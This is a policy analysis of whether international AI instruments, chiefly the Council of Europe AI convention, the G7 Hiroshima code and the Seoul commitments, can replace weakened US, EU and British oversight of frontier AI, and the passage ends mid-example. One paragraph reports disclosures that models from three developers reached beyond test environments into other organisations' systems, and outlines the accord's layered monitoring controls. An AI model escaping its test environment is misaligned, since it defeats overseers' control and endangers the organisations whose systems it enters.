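# Whether international AI agreements can make up for weaker national oversight of frontier AI

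## What national oversight does and what an international agreement can replace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. National oversight consists of the laws, agencies and procedures a government uses to find out what a developer is making, examine it, and restrain the developer if necessary. In 2025 and 2026 several governments retreated from parts of this oversight by repealing, delaying, narrowing or blocking rules, or by replacing them with voluntary arrangements. By then the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, had already opened an AI treaty for signature. The G7 group of advanced economies had issued an AI code of conduct, and companies had made AI safety pledges at international summits.

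Suppose a country requires every frontier developer to send the government the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, before it releases a model. A new government then repeals the law. Under an international code that the country once endorsed, developers should still share these results. A company may keep sending them out of habit or to protect its reputation, or it may publish a shorter version or stop, but officials can no longer demand them. Whether an international agreement can replace that power depends on whom it is addressed to, whether it creates a legal duty, and who has authority over the company.

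### Six functions of oversight

Before the repeal, a government with a full set of powers could have done six separate jobs:

- Obtaining information: the company has to file its test results with a ministry before release.
- Testing models: government scientists run their own experiments on the model and see whether the company's results hold up.
- Setting standards: a regulator decides how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model on public sale.
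- Stopping or penalising: the regulator blocks a model that fails, or fines a company that released it anyway.
- Responding to incidents: criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the company has to report it within days, and an agency traces the failure and warns other hospitals.
- Giving remedies to people harmed: patients whose treatment the attack delayed can go to court and win damages.

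A government can do one of these jobs without doing the next. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the only evaluative purpose it gives the 30 days is to identify which models the scheme covers. Another US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does evaluate models before release, under agreements with developers. It is unclear whether the two arrangements will be connected. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, so it gives no official the power to hold back a release.

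The functions depend on one another. A regulator can hardly fine a company without a standard that the company has broken and information that proves it. A victim cannot sue over an AI system without learning that one was involved. A government that gives up only its right to information may therefore struggle to use its remaining powers. The functions also differ in how much state power they need. An international committee can write a standard, and a company can publish a report because a code recommends it, but only a regulator or court with authority over the company can block a release or award damages.

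An international agreement should be compared with what a state did before it weakened its oversight, which was sometimes to run a voluntary scheme of its own. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first findings of a 40-expert panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI, describes oversight that was already thin. Companies largely design the methods that assess their own models. Some disclosures are mandatory, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". International agreements therefore compare more favourably with earlier national oversight than they would with an ideal regulator.

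### Treaties, soft law and the steps to a legal duty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith. Soft law consists of declarations, codes and pledges that set expectations without creating a legal duty. An agreement's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are only stating aspirations, yet the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

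A state usually joins a large treaty in stages. It first signs, which shows that it is willing to continue the process. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet oblige the state to carry the treaty out, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state agrees to be bound when it ratifies, and the time between signing and ratifying allows its government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified. A state can therefore ratify a treaty and still have no duty to carry it out, because too few others have ratified.

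The Council of Europe's AI treaty was not in force in October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

States can also adjust what they accept. A reservation is a state's statement that excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty for that state. A treaty may forbid reservations, and no reservation may contradict the treaty's object and purpose. A declaration under a treaty, which is different from a free-standing political declaration, is a state's statement of how it will apply the treaty or which permitted option it chooses. When Norway signed the AI treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine declared that it would take "other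 appropriate measures" towards them instead. A declaration does not alter the treaty's legal effect, but it can matter a good deal to a company where the text offers such a choice.

If the repealed duty in the example also appeared in a treaty in force, a country that had ratified the treaty would still be bound after the repeal, because the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. Under the Convention, a country that never joined would have no obligation under the treaty unless it consented to one. Even if the treaty binds the country, the company may have no duty to file anything until the country legislates again, though the other parties would have a complaint against the country.

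A company's own pledge survives a change of government at home because the company made it, not the government. But the pledge is voluntary, so the company can scale it back or drop it.

### The three families of instrument

| Instrument | Date | Whom it addresses | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convention: the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Open for signature since September 2024 | States and the European Union | Yes, for those that ratify, once it is in force; not in force in October 2026 |
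| The Hiroshima process: the G7's code of conduct, with a public reporting framework run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation | Code from 2023; latest update of the reporting framework in May 2026 | Organisations that develop advanced AI | No |
| The summit commitments, above all the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul | May 2024 | Companies; separate summit statements address states | No |

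None of the instruments in the table places a legal duty directly on companies. The convention can create legal duties, but they reach developers only through states. The other two instruments address developers directly, but compliance is voluntary.

Voluntary texts do reach some companies from countries that have not signed the convention, such as China and the United Arab Emirates. Firms from both countries were among the 16 companies that the UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, initially counted as backing the commitments. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

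### Why the location of developers matters

A government's power over a company rests largely on territory. It can send inspectors to a data centre, obtain documents through its courts, and seize assets if the company refuses to pay a fine. A treaty relies on its parties to use these powers, so how much of frontier AI it can govern depends on where developers and their machines are.

The computing clusters, or AI supercomputers, that companies use to train frontier models are concentrated in very few places and are hard to move or replace. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, public and private. China held 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the largest cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained 200,000 AI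 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 megawatts of power.

The panel's percentages are less certain than they look. They come from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled from public information on some 500 systems. "The 500 largest" are therefore the largest that outsiders could find in early 2025, and the researchers estimate that they account for only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The researchers still believe that the shares are broadly representative, but they warn that coverage varies between companies and sectors and that country shares could change dramatically.

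A machine's location also doesn't determine who controls it. People can rent a machine on another continent through a cloud service, and companies build abroad. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* includes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati firm G42 is to build and to operate with several US companies. Still, counting by owner gives a similar result to counting by location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

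The American lead is smaller when measured by the number of models. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, or 55% of the total, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. However, "notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and the United Nations panel finds that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

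If every country except the United States and China ratified a strict agreement, its parties would have territorial jurisdiction over only about a tenth of the known computing capacity. American ratification alone would add three quarters of the total. The United States has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, and China has not signed it.

Other governments have some leverage. Single companies in Europe and East Asia hold 80% or more of the world market for some steps in making advanced chips, and developers want foreign customers, whose governments can set conditions for market entry. Taking over the testing of models would be harder. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, according to the panel, so access to a model would not be enough.

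### Three meanings of "compensate"

People who hope an international agreement will make up for weaker national oversight may have any of three results in mind, and each requires different evidence.

In the strict sense, an international agreement makes up for weaker national oversight when it performs, for the same developers, an oversight function that a state has given up. In the example of the repealed law, one would check whether someone outside the company still receives the test results, in similar detail, and whether the company could refuse to provide them. Reports from a developer in another country would be welcome but would not replace that function. Replacement can also be partial, since a voluntary public report may restore much of the lost information but not the power to stop a release.

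More modestly, an agreement might preserve a standard until national rules return. A later legislature could then start from the definitions and reporting habits that the agreement preserved. The evidence for this would be that companies kept using the standard during the gap and lawmakers adopted it afterwards. But companies could ignore the standard in the meantime, and it would go out of date. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slowest of those rates, the length would double three times in a two-year gap, so a risk threshold written before the gap may fit later models badly.

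The remaining hope is that an agreement can discourage other states from weakening their oversight. When a leading country loosens its rules, others may loosen theirs for fear that their own companies will fall behind. An agreement can limit this spread if it gives governments some assurance that other countries will keep their rules. Tanner and colleagues report that the European Union's representative warned against a race to the bottom at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. That same summer, the EU postponed its own obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. The evidence that an agreement had worked in this way would be found in the laws of countries that did not loosen their rules. An agreement could succeed completely by this measure even if developers in the United States faced no more oversight than before.

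These aims can conflict when negotiators draft a text. A treaty can replace a lost function only if the state that weakened its oversight joins, and a government that has just abandoned a rule at home is unlikely to accept the same rule from abroad. Negotiators can soften the text to keep that government in, but this gives the other states less to rely on.

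## What the United States, the European Union and Britain have withdrawn and kept

Of the three, only the United States has repealed a requirement that frontier developers report to the government. The European Union has postponed rules that mainly concern particular uses of AI, but its rules for the most capable models still apply. Britain had no frontier AI law to repeal. The gap that an international agreement would have to fill is therefore mostly in American oversight. Calling the repeal "deregulation" overstates that gap, because the requirement obliged developers to do little more than provide information.

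### The federal reporting duty that ended in January 2025

President Biden created that duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. It applied to any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans and how it protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

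The order gave no official the power to block a release, and it didn't require companies to submit models for government testing. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the order, tested models under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The department proposed a regulation that would have made developers report every quarter, but never finalized it.

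President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful". Congress had never voted on the reporting duty, so Trump could end it without Congress. Federal officials lost their legal right to test results and security information but kept the testing, which had always been voluntary. The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the centre made new testing agreements with developers in May 2026.

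### The federal campaign against state laws

After the federal duty ended, the binding American rules for frontier developers came from the states, and the administration set out to remove those too. Overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, normally takes an act of Congress. Congress refused at first, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on catastrophic risks from AI, describes the moratorium as a plan to replace AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing".

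In December 2025 Trump tried to reach the same result without Congress. Executive Order 14365 told the Justice Department to set up a unit to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. The Attorney General announced the unit in a January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). Creating the unit changed no company's obligations. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that Commerce must first refer a state law to the unit, and that the law is struck down only if the government then wins in court.

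The campaign moved slowly. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline and still had not released the list. On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department intervened in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over its AI law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order.

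Colorado's law targeted discrimination by automated decision systems, for instance in hiring, and had little to do with frontier risks. Bullock reports that the state has since replaced it with a lighter law. The federal suit may have sped up the change, but efforts to amend the law began before the Justice Department stepped in.

The White House returned to Congress in March 2026 with a legislative framework that recommended, among other measures, barring states from regulating AI development. In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would make frontier developers publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to write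 binding rules. In exchange, it would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace one California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data, and part of another, on watermarking, according to a Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax. Bullock expects courts to find that it displaces more state law than that, because it defines development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Courts have tended to judge a state law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state child-safety law for chatbot operators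 if an operator could comply only by having the model retrained.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the trade in July. They and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would preempt state duties only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The federal side is much stronger than anything in Biden's order:

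- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would face an annual compliance audit.
- The very largest would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.
- The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying.

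The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it before ending in January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but sees a chance for a federal standard and tougher oversight.

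### What the federal government took back in 2026

By the time the two representatives published their draft, the administration had begun to change course. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards among officials who had spent months dismissing such dangers. Some discussed licensing frontier models before release, as the government does with medicines.

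Executive Order 14409, the 2 June order with the voluntary 30-day access period, stopped well short of that. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The scheme covers only models above a threshold of cyber capability, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

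It is not fully clear what officials would do with the 30 days. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the access as being for government tests, and Bullock describes a programme under the National Security Agency to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities. Even if the tests are thorough, the order covers less than Biden's reporting duty did, because a company may refuse and the scheme excludes a model that could help make a pathogen but has modest hacking skills.

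The administration has kept secret the details that might have settled the matter. Agencies finished the framework for the scheme by their deadline of 1 August. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Officials may be learning a great deal from the scheme, but other governments and the public can't tell whether they are, or compare its standards with those in an international code.

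On 12 June, ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration invoked export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The federal government can therefore stop a frontier model, but in this case officials used a law designed for other purposes, gave the company no hearing, and may have exceeded their legal authority. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

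The administration then relied on the companies again. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees them all.

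The accord creates no regulatory requirement, and the auditors report to the board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". For the six functions, the accord adds a promise of outside checking to what companies were already doing, but no official is entitled to see the results.

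### The state laws that still bind developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the closest American substitute for the lost federal duty. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model and its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

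New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same publication duties from 1 January 2027, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator with some power to write further rules. Illinois has added a third law, which requires outside audits, though Bullock doubts that they will be thorough. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules that might stop auditors from competing to be lenient.

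These laws restore some of the disclosure that Biden's order required. The order entitled officials to test results, whereas California mostly requires public documents, and companies decide how detailed those are. xAI meets the requirement with a framework that describes its practices in what Bullock calls "cursory and general terms", and California has no realistic way to demand more. The states' rules on incidents go further than the order's did, but none of the three lets officials block a release.

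Federal action has not overturned SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Justice Department targeted Colorado first, and the bills that would displace the frontier laws have not passed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025 and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The December order did not stop state legislators, and six months later states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

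People harmed by AI still depend mostly on ordinary courts and general law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies in November 2026 to halt further development of their models. No American regulator has standing authority to order such a halt, and the suit will test whether judges are willing to do so. Both federal drafts would preserve generally applicable laws, so even a broad preemption statute would still allow some suits under those laws.

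### What the European Union delayed and Britain never enacted

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

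The delay matters to a job applicant rejected by a faulty system, because the system's supplier doesn't yet have to meet the Act's standards on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. It matters much less for frontier oversight, because the Omnibus didn't change the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

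In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove fault. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers software and helps people who suffer injury, damaged property or lost data, but not someone who loses a job because of a biased algorithm.

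Britain has retreated from the Labour party's 2024 promise to bind the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government has introduced no such bill, preferring to seek international principles first. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has one of the strongest government testing teams in the world, but it depends on companies to give it access to their models. Because Britain has never had a frontier AI law, an international agreement would have to supply its first.

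### The arguments for and against the rollback

Supporters of the American rollback first cite competition with China. Newsday reported that Trump cancelled the first signing of the June order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Supporters argue that a rule that slows American companies does not make the world safer, because a Chinese developer with fewer restraints would reach the same capabilities soon after. The Attorney General's memo also objects to the cost of complying with up to 50 different state regimes, which it says falls hardest on start-ups.

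The start-up argument is weak against the frontier laws. Most of SB 53 does not apply to a young company with little revenue, and almost no such company can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The patchwork is also less varied than the memo implies, since Bullock finds the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. The argument is stronger against the many other state laws on chatbots, hiring and training data, which apply to many smaller firms. The China argument is harder to test, but publishing a safety framework costs little compared with a frontier training run, so a large effect on the race seems unlikely. That argument is stronger only for rules that could delay a release.

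Some also argue that governments wrote rules too early. The European Commission defended its delay partly by saying that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Missing standards are a real problem for detailed product rules, but AI changes within months, so waiting for settled knowledge could mean waiting indefinitely. One solution is the FRONTIER Act's approach, in which Congress would set the duties and an official could raise the thresholds by regulation as models change.

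The best argument for preemption is that the country needs one national standard, and some advocates of stricter oversight agree. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the expertise and resources to run a serious auditing regime, and that it should start building them now. He still judged the June draft, as written, to be worse than nothing. Its broad preemption would have blocked laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029 as risks became clearer, and Congress legislates so rarely that a framework fit for 2026 could stay in place long after it was out of date.

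The effect on oversight therefore depends on what replaces the state laws. The 2025 moratorium offered no replacement, while the FRONTIER Act would replace state duties with stronger federal ones on the same subjects. The Fable 5 episode also suggests that fewer rules do not necessarily give companies more freedom. Without a statute, Anthropic faced a sudden prohibition and had no settled procedure for contesting it.

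### The American position on global governance

The same government has openly opposed letting international bodies take over the oversight of AI. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Kratsios repeated his position that month at the AI summit in New Delhi.

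The United States is less opposed to international cooperation on AI in practice than in its officials' speeches. It joined the New Delhi summit's declaration, which created no duties. It remains in the G7 and the OECD, the two bodies behind the Hiroshima process, and at the G7's 2025 summit Trump joined a statement on spreading the use of AI through the economy. The June draft in Congress would have directed agencies to form coalitions with allied governments on research and technical standards. Washington's pattern is to accept voluntary cooperation, above all among allies, and to refuse any arrangement that could give an outside body authority over American developers.

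The table shows the status of each function for frontier models in early December 2026. "Mandatory" means that the law requires the developer to act or gives officials the power to act.

| Function | US federal government | US states | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Voluntary; mandatory until January 2025 | Mandatory in California; in New York from January 2027 | Mandatory | Voluntary |
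| Testing models | Voluntary | Absent; Illinois has legislated for private audits | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Setting standards | Voluntary; the June scheme's framework is secret | Mandatory to publish and follow a framework, but the company sets the thresholds | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Stopping or penalising | No dedicated power; export controls used against one model | Mandatory as to fines; no power to stop a release | Mandatory | Absent |
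| Responding to incidents | Voluntary | Mandatory reporting in California; in New York from January 2027 | Mandatory reporting | Voluntary |
| Giving remedies to people harmed | No frontier-specific right; general law | No frontier-specific right; general law | No frontier-specific right; product liability and general law | No frontier-specific right; general law |

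## How a treaty duty reaches an AI company

A treaty duty reaches an AI company through a series of separate decisions. A state signs the treaty and later ratifies it, and enough others do the same for it to enter into force. Each party then puts the duty into its national law, and a regulator or court applies that law to the company. Any of these steps can fail, and the company has no treaty duty to comply with until all of them are complete. The Council of Europe's AI convention has so far received only its first ratification.

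### Signature

The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened. Until signatories ratify a treaty, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention bars them from defeating its object and purpose. For example, a state that signed an agreement to return a collection of paintings could not burn them while its parliament debated ratification. The rule protects the state's ability to carry out the treaty later.

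President Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty less than five months after the United States signed the convention. That is hard to call a breach of Article 18, because the convention doesn't require that particular duty. A later president could also reissue the order, so the United States remained as able to carry out the convention as before. Lawyers disagree about how far Article 18 extends, but it gives little protection to domestic rules that a government can repeal and restore.

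A signatory that decides not to join a treaty can end this duty without following any set procedure. The Bush administration did so in 2002 with a short letter to the UN Secretary-General about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the American signature on the AI convention and recorded no statement that the United States had decided not to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, the rules that bind states through settled practice.

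### Ratification

A government can sign a treaty and leave it unratified for years without breaking any rule. In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked when Britain would ratify the convention. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, the minister gave no date and listed the international bodies that Britain works with (*AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). Clement-Jones asked again in June. The minister again gave no date, and said that the convention is flexible and gives states "broad discretion" over how to carry it out (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

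Switzerland has committed itself more firmly but is still moving slowly, because it wants to write the necessary laws before ratifying. In February 2025, its government decided to ratify the treaty. It will not open a public consultation on the draft act until spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Swiss federal communications office (OFCOM). Parliament must then pass the act, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

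The European Union needed 20 months even though its own law, the AI Act, already covered most of the same subjects. Its parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026).

In the United States, a treaty usually needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, after which the president decides whether to ratify it. The Democratic majority in the next Senate will fall far short of two-thirds. Even if enough Republicans joined the Democrats, the president, whose administration rejects international governance of AI, would still have to ratify the treaty. American ratification before January 2029 is therefore very unlikely.

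A later president might be able to join the AI convention without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents can make some international agreements with a simple majority in both chambers of Congress, or on their own authority. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury pollution without a Senate vote, on the ground that existing American law already met its terms. The AI convention gives parties so much freedom in how they carry it out that a president could try the same argument. But that argument would imply that joining required no change in American law.

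### Five ratifications, three of them from member states

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. Under the text published by the Council of Europe, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the last necessary ratification arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would bind its parties from 1 April 2027.

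The EU's ratification was still the only one in the treaty record in October 2026, and there was no sign of a second by early December. It counts toward the five ratifications the convention needs because the EU is a signatory. It does not count toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members because the EU is not a member, although all 27 of its countries are. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

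Those three can't come from France, Germany or any other EU country, which rules out 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the ratification on behalf of the member governments, states that "only the Union should become a party" because the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act and other EU law that the Union has exclusive power to join it.

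The one exception is if the EU doesn't get the 27 votes it wants in the conference of the convention's parties. The European Commission is then to propose that the 27 member countries join alongside the Union. But the parties will settle the voting rules only after the convention has entered into force, so this provision can't supply the missing ratifications.

That leaves 19 member states outside the EU, of which 15 have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may find it easiest to ratify early, because they take part in the EU's single market and adopt much of its product law. The fourth ratification could come from any of the 15, or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay, which have signed but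 are not members of the organisation.

Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could bring the convention into force together with the EU. None of these four countries is home to a frontier developer, so entry into force would show little about how much the convention constrains frontier AI. It would, however, open the convention to new countries. Only members of the Council of Europe, the EU and the 11 other states that took part in the negotiations may sign now. China did not take part, so it could join only after entry into force, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

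The treaty record contradicts websites that say the convention has been in force since 1 November 2025. One example is Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), an article on the site of the auditing firm BABL AI, which includes an update giving that date and listing Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. According to the treaty record, Britain and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has not signed. The British minister was also asked in June 2026 when Britain would ratify, which would make little sense if it had ratified in 2025.

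### National law, regulators and courts

Once a treaty is in force, each country's constitution determines whether it can affect a company directly. In Britain, a treaty changes nobody's legal rights until Parliament legislates. The United States Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme law of the land", but courts directly enforce only self-executing treaties, which operate as domestic law without a further statute.

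*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows the consequence. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. Under the UN Charter, each member state "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to comply, but it read those words as a promise of government action that American courts could not enforce until Congress passed a law. It also held that President Bush could not turn the promise into domestic law on his own by instructing Texas courts to carry out the review, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

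The main duties in the AI convention look even less like enforceable law. They typically begin "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures", which lets governments choose the measures and decide the details. An American court would almost certainly hold that such a clause is not self-executing. *No Swiss AI Act*, by the law firm Bär & Karrer, reaches the same conclusion for Switzerland, where judges apply treaty provisions directly if they are precise enough. The convention does not bind private parties there, and nobody can base a claim on it until Swiss law changes.

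The word "maintain" creates another weak point, because a government may rely on rules it already has. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is a guide to the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation, says new and existing measures may be "equally sufficient". Measures may also be non-binding, and the report mentions "industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation". The British minister offered sector-led regulation as an acceptable form of implementation. In Switzerland, an advisory meeting concentrated on voluntary commitments by industries, codes of ethics and standards, although the country is also preparing legislation (Swiss government, *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board*, 2026). A state could therefore meet its obligations to the other parties without giving any company a new legal duty.

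The European Union shows how little ratification can change. It will carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, so developers in Europe had the same obligations on 16 May 2026 as the day before. That summer the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The convention was not yet in force, so it could not have prevented the delay. Even if it had been in force, the EU could have argued that a delay of about a year left adequate measures in place.

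If national law contains a real duty, someone has to enforce it. The convention requires each party to have one or more independent oversight bodies with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". A government may give the job to an existing authority, such as a data-protection regulator, and the body may sit inside a government department if it is independent enough. An existing authority might have no one who can evaluate a frontier model. Oversight bodies also oversee the convention's duties only as national law gives effect to them, so if that law is weak, even a capable regulator has little to enforce. The company can challenge the regulator's decision in court or, if the fine is small, pay it and continue as before.

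### One duty and a California developer

Article 16 of the convention requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include documentation of the risks and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Suppose a company in San Francisco with more than $500 million in annual revenue is about to release a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The convention doesn't mention such weapons, but a threat to thousands of lives presumably counts as a risk to human rights.

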